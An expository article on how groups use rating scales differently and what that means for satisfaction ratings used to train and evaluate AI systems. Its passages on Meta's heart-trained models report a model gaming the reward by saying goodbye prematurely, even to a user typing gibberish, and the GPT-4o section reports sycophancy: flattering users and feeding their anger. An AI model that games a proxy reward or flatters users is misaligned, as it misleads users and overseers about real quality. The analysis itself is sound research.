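# Group differences in rating-scale use and the satisfaction ratings given to AI systems

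## What does a satisfaction rating measure, and how do AI developers use it?

A satisfaction rating is a number, label, or thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a person gives to show how pleased they are with something, such as an answer, a service, or their life as a whole. Companies that build AI systems collect these ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users, and use them to train and evaluate the systems. People use rating scales differently, and some of these differences are between groups. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with questions about happiness and health. It arises for AI when two groups of users give an assistant different scores, because one group may be getting worse service or may only be using the scale differently.

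Suppose a man and a woman ask a chatbot the same question, get identical answers, and rate them 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. She may have got more out of the answer because she needed it more. They may have been equally pleased, but she gives high numbers more readily. They may have different reference points, meaning the person, past experience or expectation that a rater uses for comparison. She may be comparing the chatbot with the search engine she used last year, and he with a friend who is a doctor. The gap could also come from adaptation, a change in feelings or standards after living with something for a while, if he has used the chatbot daily for two years and no longer notices what would once have delighted him. Or they may have answered different questions, he whether the answer was correct and she whether the exchange was pleasant. The ratings are consistent with any of these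 explanations or any combination of them, and he may even have been the more satisfied of the two.

When one user rates an answer lower than another does, a developer would want to know whether that user got less out of the answer or just gives high ratings less often, because only the first gives the developer something to fix.

### From a feeling to a number

In *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, Oswald (2008) used the term "reporting function" for the rule r that connects how happy a person is, h, to the mark the person makes on a survey form, R, so that R = r(h). Surveys show reported happiness rising more and more slowly with income. Oswald argued that this doesn't establish that each extra pound buys less happiness than the one before, as many researchers had concluded. Even if every extra pound added the same amount of happiness, reported happiness would flatten if people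 became reluctant to mark themselves near the top of the scale. As long as r rises with h, researchers can use a survey to find the direction of an effect. To find its shape, they would also need to know the shape of r, which nobody can observe because nobody can measure h in units of its own.

People's ratings of their own height can be checked against measurements. Oswald asked 219 students to mark their height relative to their own gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them. Within each sex, the ratings rose with actual height in close to a straight line, with a correlation of about 0.8. Oswald also mentions in passing that the men's average rating was 6.0 out of 10 and the women's was 4.9. These averages should have been about the same if everyone had followed the instruction and used the line in the same way. The ratings alone are not enough to determine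 whether men rate themselves higher for the same relative height or some students ignored the instruction and compared themselves with everybody.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, took up the reporting function for surveys in which "one person's 70 corresponds to another person's 80", and boiled the differences between people down to two numbers each. They do not try to recover h. Their underlying quantity is the report that the average respondent would make in the same state, and each person's own report is a straight-line function of it:

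report = shifter + stretcher × underlying satisfaction

The shifter is how far a rater's reports lie above or below the average rater's for the same underlying level. The stretcher is how widely the rater spreads reports for the same underlying differences. Across the population, the shifter averages 0 and the stretcher averages 1.

Say Ana has a shifter of +1 and a stretcher of 1. An answer that the average rater would score 7 gets an 8 from Ana, and an answer worth 4 gets a 5. She is one point generous everywhere. Ben has a stretcher of 0.5: where the average rater goes up by four points, Ben goes up by two. Read literally, the equation would then have Ben, with no shifter, scoring every answer at half the usual number, which is not how people who bunch their scores behave. They bunch them around some middling value. Benjamin and colleagues therefore measure both quantities from a pivot,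 which in their data lay near 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. With a pivot of 6 on a ten-point scale, the equation becomes

report − 6 = shifter + stretcher × (underlying satisfaction − 6)

and Ben gives a 7 where the average rater gives an 8, and a 5 where the average rater gives a 4. Whether Ben is a harsh rater thus has no single answer: he is harsh on good work and lenient on bad. As for the two chatbot users, a shifter of −1, a shifter of +1 and a shared underlying level of 7 are enough to produce the 6 and the 8.

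The straight line is an approximation, but it assumes less than it seems to, because it only converts one person's reports into another's. Even if the steps on two people's scales are unequal near the top, a straight line still converts between them as long as the steps are unequal in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the separate question of whether the steps are equal, so that going from 6 to 7 takes as much added satisfaction as going from 8 to 9. In their experiments, people departed from equal steps only mildly. They then re-ran the regressions in papers on well-being from leading economics journals. Plausible departures from equal steps could reverse the direction of about 20% of the results, and this share rose to about 60% when they assumed only the order of the answers. The sizes of effects were less reliable than their directions.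 For example, the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could change by a factor of ten. If ratings of AI behave the same way, a finding that users prefer the new version is more reliable than a finding that they like it twice as much.

### How feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. People then compare answers written by models. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second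 answer.

From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a model trained on human feedback to predict how people would score an answer. It is often itself a language model, with the last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the reward r. The usual formula for turning rewards into predicted choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

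If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

In the last step, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward model predicts people's ratings imperfectly, and with enough training a system will find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

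Feedback can include graded ratings as well as choices between two answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deals with annotators who choose an answer and also rate, on a scale, how much better it is. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on single answers instead of pairs. Each answer has one of four ordered labels drawn from real users' feedback, and the method does not assume that the gaps between labels are equal. Training on single answers pools labels from different people, whereas a choice between two answers compares one person's own judgments.

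Besides training systems on ratings, developers use them to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Anyone who holds the ratings can also break them down by country, age or language and treat the result as evidence of how well a system serves each population.

### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained on ordinary users' reactions. They worried that paid annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not want what users want. They looked for a reaction in the Meta AI chatbot that could stand in for satisfaction, and concede that choosing such a signal often begins with "vibes". They then checked the candidates against whether people were still using the chatbot in their second week. A first-day share of heart reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying.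 The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. They chose the heart, though its lead over the thumbs-up was slim and the link with staying is only a correlation, adjusted for factors such as how many prompts people sent on the first day.

Hearts are rare, at roughly one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues assembled a million training examples, raising the share of hearts to one in ten, and fitted a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that an answer will get a heart. They counted an answer without a heart as zero, so the data didn't distinguish a user who hated the answer from one who never presses hearts. In the terms used above, a user's readiness to press the heart works much like a shifter, and the reward model can't adjust for it because its only inputs are the conversation and the answer.

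They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users got one of the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
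|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was from 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand prompts. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to receive one. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

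Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim that satisfaction rose along with the number of hearts. The reporting function helps explain why they are right to be careful. Training can raise reported satisfaction by making users more satisfied or by creating circumstances in which they report more freely, as a premature goodbye does. Some of the added hearts may well reflect real pleasure in a warmer tone, but the count does not separate these from hearts that users gave because they were reporting more freely.

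*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models already in use, is more critical of the same idea. Its developers had a model that predicted thumbs-up, and in a small study its scores agreed well with those of their ordinary reward model. After a failed experiment, however, they stopped optimizing against it and used it only to help rank candidate answers. Users tended to pass over a clarifying question and reward the final answer, and, like the people who left hearts, they tended to reward goodbyes. The ratio of approval to disapproval also varied considerably by type of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict approval well from the type of conversation, regardless of the quality of the answer, and differences in baseline approval would carry over into its scores. These differences were between kinds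 of conversation, not groups of people, but it would be surprising if all groups had the same kinds of conversation.

### Judging new versions

Han and colleagues also used P[Love] without training on it. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them optimized for hearts, and scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate seen in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but a correlation that high makes the score useful for screening releases, and they recommend using it to stop any that would lower the heart rate. They warn against using it alone, since it mostly measures positive tone.

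Giving user approval too much weight in release decisions can lead a developer to release a model that flatters people, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

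The episode is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. No one has published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

It is easier to see why the checks failed. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried this version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their concern against the users' approval and launched anyway. It later called this "the wrong call". Thumbs ratings had been part of both the training and the checks. A system trained to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval whether or not users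 are better off, so the checks were weakest at detecting the fault that training had introduced.

### Predicting the rating

Most users never rate anything, so developers would like to infer satisfaction from their behavior. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this for AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above the ordinary results. The researchers, from Renmin University of China and Baidu, used logs of 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of an unnamed company's search engine, where users could rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale in a pop-up beneath the overview.

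Behavior is hard to interpret in this setting. A long stay on a web page below the overview may mean that the overview failed, or that it made the reader curious. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model interpret each piece of behavior (time on screen, clicks, a reworded query) in context before it predicts a score from 1 to 5. The predicted scores correlated at 0.46 with users' own scores, compared with 0.41 for the best existing method and at most 0.32 for automatic measures of the overview's quality. The average error was a little over one point.

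Some of that error presumably comes from people who felt and behaved the same but gave different scores. These logs can't show how much, because with about 1.2 ratings per user, it is impossible to tell whether someone who gave a 3 gives everything a 3. A smaller laboratory set in the same study has 554 queries from 31 participants, or about 18 ratings each, which would at least make it possible to check for such habits. The study uses one prediction rule for everybody. Wang and colleagues suggest using the predicted scores as a reward for training overviews, which would make any differences in scale use in the pooled ratings part of the target.

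### Which uses need a shared scale?

Differences in how people use a rating scale distort results when one person's score is compared with another's. Pairwise comparison looks like an attractive remedy because each person only picks the better of two answers. A tendency to rate everything higher or lower shifts both answers' scores by the same amount, and a tendency to spread scores out or bunch them together multiplies both by the same positive number, so neither changes which answer ranks higher.

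In a randomized test of two versions, different people rate each version, but chance assigns generous and stingy raters to both alike, so on average the shifters cancel. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this assumes the new version does not itself change how people use the scale. Raters with large stretchers also count for more, because someone who ranges from 2 to 10 moves an average further than someone who stays between 5 and 7. If the wide-ranging raters happen to gain from a change and the others lose, the average score can rise while average satisfaction falls. So raters don't need to share a zero point, but their stretchers must be unrelated to who benefits. Comparing this year's scores with last year's without randomization requires further assumptions, because the raters may have changed along with the system.

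When developers train a reward model on ratings of single answers, they unintentionally compare users with one another. They fit the model to everyone's hearts, thumbs or five-point scores together, so an answer that one user left without a heart counts as worse than one that another user gave a heart.

Satisfaction ratings can be compared between populations only if those populations use the rating scale in the same way. Suppose users in one country approve of 70% of an assistant's answers and users in another approve of 50%. The gap could come from the quality of the service or from users' readiness to approve, and no experiment can randomly assign people to countries to find out which. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", and that one default personality could not suit them all. The company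 could use thumbs-up ratings to find out whom the default suits least only if a thumbs-up meant the same thing in each of those cultures.

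## How much do groups differ in the way they use rating scales?

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question asks. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing or rating high, extreme responding is a preference for the end points of a scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Roughly, acquiescence raises ratings, extreme responding spreads them out, and midpoint responding pulls them closer together. Countries differ in all three, sometimes by enough to change how they rank on a survey. Differences between social groups within a country are mostly smaller, and studies often disagree about them.

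### Measuring a response style

Suppose someone answers 20 questions on unrelated subjects, using a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The person chooses 5 six times, 4 four times, 3 five times, 2 twice and 1 three times. Then

acquiescence = answers of 4 or 5 ÷ all answers = 10/20 = 0.50

extreme responding = answers of 1 or 5 ÷ all answers except 3 = 9/15 = 0.60

midpoint responding = answers of 3 ÷ all answers = 5/20 = 0.25

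Some researchers also subtract the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones to get net acquiescence, which is 0.25 here. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) used the same formula for extreme responding in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*. They left out the midpoint because it doesn't express agreement with either end.

The questions need to be on unrelated subjects. If all 20 were about one chatbot, ten agreeing answers might only mean that the person likes the chatbot. Few people have a reason to agree with everything on a mixed list, so a high score is better evidence of a habit of agreeing. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, a review of the field, recommend five such questions for each style in an ordinary survey and 10 to 14 in a study of response styles. Most people who rate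 an AI system's answers give far fewer ratings than that, and nearly all their ratings are on the same subject.

Researchers can use pairs of opposite statements. Someone who agrees both that a service is reliable and that it is unreliable is probably acquiescing, though they may have misread the second statement. Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same invented people or cases, so that differences in the ratings must come from the raters.

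These methods sometimes pick out different people. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a comparison between dedicated style questions and a count of answers to a survey's ordinary questions. Both methods gave the same average level of acquiescence, but different people often scored high on each. The methods agreed much more closely on extreme responding, so findings about it probably deserve more trust.

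Extreme responding spreads scores out, and it also changes the average unless people are equally likely to answer on either side of the midpoint. Mõttus and colleagues explain that when most people answer above the midpoint, those who prefer end points turn their 4s into 5s far more often than their 2s into 1s, which raises their average. Satisfaction ratings are usually above the midpoint, so a group that prefers end points will tend to look more satisfied.

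Response styles can also create correlations. In one set of marketing surveys that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, people who were more conscious of their health also appeared to be more ethnocentric, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles.

### Differences between countries

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared high school students' answers to 57 questions with seven-point scales in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*. The sample included 944 students from Sendai, Japan; 1,357 from Taipei; 687 from Edmonton and Calgary, Canada; and 2,174 from two areas of the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the US students chose the end points more often than any other group. Within each group, students with more individualist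 views used the end points more. With over 5,000 students, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. These differences were small and generally did not alter the comparisons of average answers between countries.

Harzing found larger differences in a 2006 study of 26 countries, summarized in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022). People in Southern Europe and most of Latin America acquiesced more than people in Northern and Western Europe. Of the 26 countries, Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint responding. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favored the midpoint, but their acquiescence was about average. Respondents in Malaysia and India showed nearly the reverse of the Chinese pattern. "Asian" is therefore a poor label for a response style. Within Malaysia, the response habits of ethnic Chinese generally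 fell between those of Malays and those of people in China and Hong Kong.

In a later study, Harzing and 26 collaborators found that differences between countries were smaller when people answered in English than when they answered in their own languages. Part of this reduction probably comes from how people use a scale in a foreign language. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people answering in a second language agree less, avoid the end points and choose the midpoint more often. A company that collects all its ratings through an English interface could therefore underestimate how much its users differ and mistake a difference in fluency for a difference in satisfaction.

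Researchers have tried to trace these patterns to cultural values. *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (Johnson, Shavitt and Holbrook, 2011) reviewed evidence from ethnic groups within countries, comparisons between countries, and direct measures of values, and found that people with a collectivist outlook tend more than individualists to give answers that make them look good. The cultural explanation for acquiescence seems to depend on how the question is asked. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations using two formats. When people rated their agreement with statements, acquiescence was strongest among those who saw themselves as similar to others, and in cultures that prize harmony. When people compared themselves with short portraits of others, it was strongest among those who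 saw themselves as self-reliant but also connected to others, and in cultures that prize self-reliance. Extreme responding varied less between the formats and was associated with self-reliance in both. A country's acquiescence on one kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of its acquiescence on another, and agree–disagree surveys are weak evidence of how it would affect star or thumbs ratings.

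Mõttus and colleagues come closest to separating raters' habits from the thing being rated. They asked 2,965 university students, in 22 samples from 20 countries, to rate 30 invented people whose conscientiousness ranged from very low to very high, and used those ratings to measure each student's rating style. The students also rated themselves. Extreme responding was lowest in Hong Kong, and also low in South Korea, Germany and Japan. It was highest in Changchun, in northeastern China, and also high in several African samples and in Malaysia, the Philippines and Poland. The United States, Australia and most of Europe were in between.

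In samples where students rated the invented people more extremely, students also rated themselves as more conscientious, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Mõttus and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of each sample's self-rating rank that its extreme and midpoint responding predicted. The corrected ranking correlated at only 0.68 with the original. Among the 22 samples, Hong Kong rose 11 places, Germany 8 and South Korea 7, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7.

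The same correction hardly changed individual students' scores, and the correlation between their scores before and after it was 0.98. Differences between samples accounted for only 8.2% of the variation in extreme responding, and most of the rest was between students in the same sample. When researchers average over a hundred or more students, these individual differences largely cancel out, but the difference between samples remains and can still change how countries rank.

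The correction also weakened the puzzling finding that students in richer countries rated themselves as less conscientious. The correlation between national income and self-ratings shrank from −0.71 to −0.33, and with 22 samples a correlation that small could be due to chance. This is suggestive, but regression removes everything that the two rankings share. If students in some countries both answer more extremely and are more conscientious, the correction also removed a real difference along with the false one.

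The same ratings can also be used to check whether countries have different standards for calling someone conscientious. *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (2012) found that these differences were small and that correcting for them changed the ranking little. In these data, countries differed more in how much they used the ends of the scale than in how high they set their standards.

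### Education, income, age and ethnicity

Education has the most consistent link with response style. In *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, Meisenberg and Williams (2008) found that both acquiescence and extreme responding were more common among less educated people in the World Values Survey. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) analyzed the answers of 152,514 people in 22 countries to factual questions from an international survey of adult skills. People with less education and weaker literacy chose the end points more, but people who chose the end points more tended to acquiesce less. The two studies' findings therefore match for extreme responding but not for acquiescence. Some studies in Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's review found no link between education and extreme responding.

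According to Barrington-Leigh's *The econometrics of happiness* (2024), some less-educated respondents appear to consider only the bottom, middle and top of a scale from 0 to 10, perhaps because they are less at ease with numbers. If such a person picks whichever of 0, 5 and 10 is nearest, an underlying satisfaction of 7 becomes a 5, and an 8 becomes a 10. Someone who uses the full scale and has an underlying satisfaction of 9 reports a 9, and so appears less satisfied than the person with an 8. Shifting or stretching the reported scores cannot undo this, because the same 10 may stand for an 8, a 9 or a 10.

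This rounding raises a group's average if its members' underlying satisfaction is mostly 8 or 9, and lowers it if it is mostly 6 or 7. Barrington-Leigh cites an earlier finding that fits the pattern: people who rated their lives 10 out of 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who said 9. Surveys had long suggested that extra education adds little to life satisfaction, or even reduces it, once researchers account for income. Barrington-Leigh's model of the rounding, applied to surveys from Canada, Britain and Australia, overturned this result. It also overturned an apparent finding of high life satisfaction among First Nations and Métis people in Canada, despite their disadvantages. The model infers who is rounding from the pattern of answers, so the accuracy of these corrections depends on its assumption about why there are so many 10s.

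Income predicts this rounding less strongly than education does. More generally, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people with lower incomes and social status tend to show more acquiescence and more extreme responding.

Studies disagree on whether extreme responding rises with age, falls or stays the same, which may be because their samples had different mixes of ages. *Extreme Response Style*, a meta-analysis by Batchelor and Miao (2016), found that the relationship is not a straight line. One study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review found the most extreme responding among the young and the old, and the least in middle age. If that is the true pattern, a sample with few young people will show a rise with age, and one with few old people will show a fall.

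There is no comparable explanation for gender. Some studies have found that women use the end points more, some that men do, and others that there is no difference. In a study of students by Mõttus and colleagues, women used the end points more, but gender accounted for only 2% of the variation.

Much of the research on ethnicity comes from the United States. Bachman and O'Malley (1984), in *Yea-saying, Nay-saying, and Going to Extremes*, compared Black and white respondents aged 15 to 23 in three national surveys. Black respondents used the extreme categories more, especially the positive end of agree–disagree scales. Southerners of both races agreed more, but controlling for where people lived did little to reduce the difference between Black and white respondents. The way an individual used the scales was about as stable over time as scores on common personality tests. *The Impacts of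 Response Styles on Black-White Differences in Self-Esteem*, which draws on six large samples of young people, raised the possibility that these differences in scale use explain part of the higher self-esteem that Black respondents report.

Ethnic differences also appear when people rate their health. *Differences in rating of health related quality of life* compared people's answers to a standard health questionnaire after accounting for their medical conditions. Asian and Black respondents were generally more likely than white respondents to choose the milder answers. For anxiety and depression, however, Asian and white respondents differed in how they used the milder categories but not the most severe ones. Smaller groups within the broad ethnic groups also answered differently from one another.

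An ethnic gap in ratings that remains after controlling for income and education may reflect differences in people's circumstances, not only in how groups use the scale. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* (Landrine and Corral, 2014) notes that in the United States, members of minorities often pay more for housing and credit than white people with the same income, and they have far less wealth. Two people matched on income may therefore live in quite different circumstances.

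### How large and how stable are the differences?

In a Belgian sample that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, demographic characteristics together explained between 1.4% and 8.3% of the variation in response styles, depending on the style. A developer who corrected every rating for the average habit of the rater's age group or education level would therefore leave most differences in scale use uncorrected, and would push some people's scores in the wrong direction.

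According to the same review, national characteristics explain about 63% of the variation in acquiescence and 75% of the variation in extreme responding in the World Values Survey. These figures are for differences between country averages, which leave out the variation among individuals. At the individual level, national characteristics explained between 1% and 5% of the variation.

The patterns may also change from one survey to the next. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, published by Statistics Canada, followed a single panel through several surveys and looked for acquiescence, extreme responding, midpoint responding and other habits. When the surveys were combined, certain age and education groups showed particular habits, but no group showed the same habits consistently from survey to survey. Differences between samples cannot explain this, because the respondents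 were the same people throughout. The inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that each group has a fixed style that researchers could measure once and then subtract.

Part of the reason may be that the situation affects how people answer. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report more acquiescence and extreme responding by telephone than on paper or online, more acquiescence under mental strain, and less extreme responding when every point on the scale has a label. They also cite studies in which individuals kept their response styles for a year, and in one case four years. Both findings can hold if people answer similar questions in the same style but change style when the subject or format changes.

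### Patient ratings

Patient ratings of health care in the United States are the closest practical parallel to ratings of AI systems. Patients rate the service they received, different groups of patients give different scores, and the scores affect rankings and pay.

Liao, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *The association between Asian patient race/ethnicity and lower satisfaction scores*, analyzed about 247,000 surveys from two large health care providers in northern California. At the first provider, after adjustment for age and sex, 68% of Asian patients and 82% of white patients gave the top answer, "very good", when asked how likely they were to recommend the practice. At the second, the figures were 73% and 86%. Gaps between white patients and Black or Latino patients were much smaller.

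Extreme responding strongly affects scores under this method, which counts only "very good" as favorable. A pleased patient who avoids end points and answers "good" counts the same as one who answers "very poor". Meta's count of hearts has a similar drawback.

Small gaps in average scores can greatly change doctors' rankings because most doctors score close together. Liao and colleagues found that a fall of 3 points out of 100, about the difference between doctors with few and many Asian patients, would move a doctor from the 58th percentile nationally to the 18th. In 2013, patient satisfaction determined about 2% of primary care doctors' pay. They concluded that scores may need adjusting for patients' ethnicity. Their data do not show whether Asian patients received worse care, and only 12% of the Asian patients at the first provider returned the survey, compared with 23% of white patients.

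Ahmedov, Pourat and colleagues (2021) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS®) survey of experiences*. CAHPS is the most widely used family of patient surveys in the United States. They used 266,327 responses to test a version of it for measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. They judged the survey suitable for comparing Asian and white patients, and took Asian patients' lower scores as evidence of worse experiences that providers should fix.

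Their test compares the survey's questions with one another. If one group marked every question down by a similar amount, the questions would still relate to each other in the same way, and the group would just appear less satisfied. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence against a general response style, and the pattern of the gaps is better evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, Asian patients scored access to care 11 points lower than white patients did, but doctors' communication only 1 point lower. That looks more like trouble getting appointments than a habit of marking everything down. However, the access questions had four answer options and the communication questions only three, and nearly everyone scored communication close to the maximum, which left little room for a gap.

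Mayer, Elliott and colleagues (2016), in *Less use of extreme response options by Asians to standardized care scenarios*, asked respondents to rate identical descriptions of care. Asian respondents chose the extreme options less often, and the researchers concluded that this may explain some of the difference in CAHPS scores. A partial explanation seems about right, since worse access to care could also contribute.

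Earlier research had found that Hispanic respondents use the end points of rating scales more, which would raise their scores. This plausible explanation failed for Spanish speakers when Fowler, Brenner and colleagues (2022) tested it in *How responding in Spanish affects CAHPS results*. They surveyed 2,850 patients of community health centers in Connecticut, 563 of whom answered in Spanish. After adjustment for age, education, health and other factors, those who answered in Spanish gave their doctors an average of 9.04 out of 10, compared with 8.65 from Hispanic patients who answered in English and 8.45 from non-Hispanic patients. Fowler and colleagues consider these differences too small to matter much, but they cite a guideline that treats 3 points out of 100 as a medium difference, and the gap between Spanish-language respondents and non-Hispanic patients is about 6 points on that scale.

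Extreme responding did not explain the gap. Of 36 comparisons of how often patients answered "always", the top category, 14 showed a significant difference, and in 10 of those the patients answering in Spanish chose it less often. A suspect translation of "usually" did not explain the gap either. Translation did seem to matter for a question about patients' own health, where Spanish speakers chose *regular* much more often than English speakers chose its counterpart, "fair".

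Fowler and colleagues then compared patients who gave similar reports of their care, such as how often the doctor listened carefully or the staff were courteous. Those answering in Spanish still rated their doctors higher, at 8.88 compared with 8.67 and 8.53 in the two comparison groups. They may have expected less of the health system, or wanted to give an answer they thought would be welcome. Some may also have received better care in ways the other questions didn't cover.

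The usual remedy is to adjust each provider's score for its patients' age, education, health and sometimes language. This can correct for a group that rates everything higher. Ahmedov and colleagues warn that it does not correct for extreme responding when most scores are near the top. In part of their analysis, they therefore grouped the 0–10 ratings into 0–6, 7–8 and 9–10, so that a patient who avoids 10 and gives a 9 no longer lowers a doctor's score. This grouping also hides any real difference between a 9 and a 10.

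Adjustment also assumes that a group's higher or lower scores come from its rating habits. de Boer, van der Hoek and colleagues (2017), in *Do effects of common case-mix adjusters on patient experiences vary*, point out that this rationale is less convincing if the effect of age or education varies between groups of patients. Fowler and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if the Connecticut health centers were serving Spanish speakers especially well, adjusting for language would take away credit the centers had earned. By the same reasoning, raising Asian patients' scores to match those of white patients would hide any real difficulty Asian patients had getting an appointment.

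## How do reference points and adaptation change reported satisfaction?

Two people who use a rating scale the same way can rate the same answer differently if they have different reference points. Reference points change with circumstances, so a person whose life gets harder may eventually report as much satisfaction as before, and a group that gets poor service may report as much as a group that gets good service.

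### Comparisons with people nearby

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, studied what they called the reference-group effect. People judge themselves against those around them, so the answers of different groups rest on different standards. Their example is height. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country may agree that he is tall because he is taller than most men he meets, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second may disagree because he is shorter than most. This problem gets worse as the real difference in height between the countries grows.

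Heine and colleagues suspected that this effect explained why questionnaires did not consistently show a cultural difference that many scholars believed existed. These scholars thought that East Asians see themselves as more bound up with their groups (more "interdependent") and less independent than North Americans do. In 76 published comparisons, 42 differences went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, about what chance would produce. Yet when 14 academics who specialized in Japan went through a standard questionnaire of 23 statements, their opinions on balance favored the expected difference on every statement.

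The researchers then gave the 16 statements the specialists agreed on most to people who knew both cultures: 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered three times, once in the usual way, once comparing themselves with most Japanese people, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans.

| Compared with | Independence, Canadians | Independence, Japanese | Interdependence, Canadians | Interdependence, Japanese |
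|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| People of the other culture | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| People of their own culture | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

On the usual questionnaire, the Canadians scored slightly higher on interdependence than the Japanese, though the difference could have been due to chance. The Japanese scored much higher when both groups compared themselves with the other culture, but the Canadians scored higher when each group compared itself with its own compatriots.

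These people may only have been repeating stereotypes about Japan and Canada. Heine and colleagues then analyzed questionnaires that did not mention any comparison, completed by about 1,700 other people, mostly students. Canadians of Asian descent scored 0.15 higher on interdependence than Canadians of European descent, and Japanese students who had never spent time in a Western country scored 0.12 higher than those who had. But the Japanese as a whole scored 0.14 lower than the Canadians. The expected difference therefore appeared within each country, where people presumably compare themselves with much the same others, but reversed between the countries. The differences are small, and the researchers did not check whom respondents compared themselves with, but stereotypes would not easily produce this pattern.

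Later evidence is mixed. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* compared national averages of conscientiousness with behavioral and demographic signs of it. The signs agreed well with popular views of each nation's character, but not with people's ratings of themselves. But students' ratings of invented people had shown only small differences in standards between countries, so differing standards probably explain only part of that mismatch.

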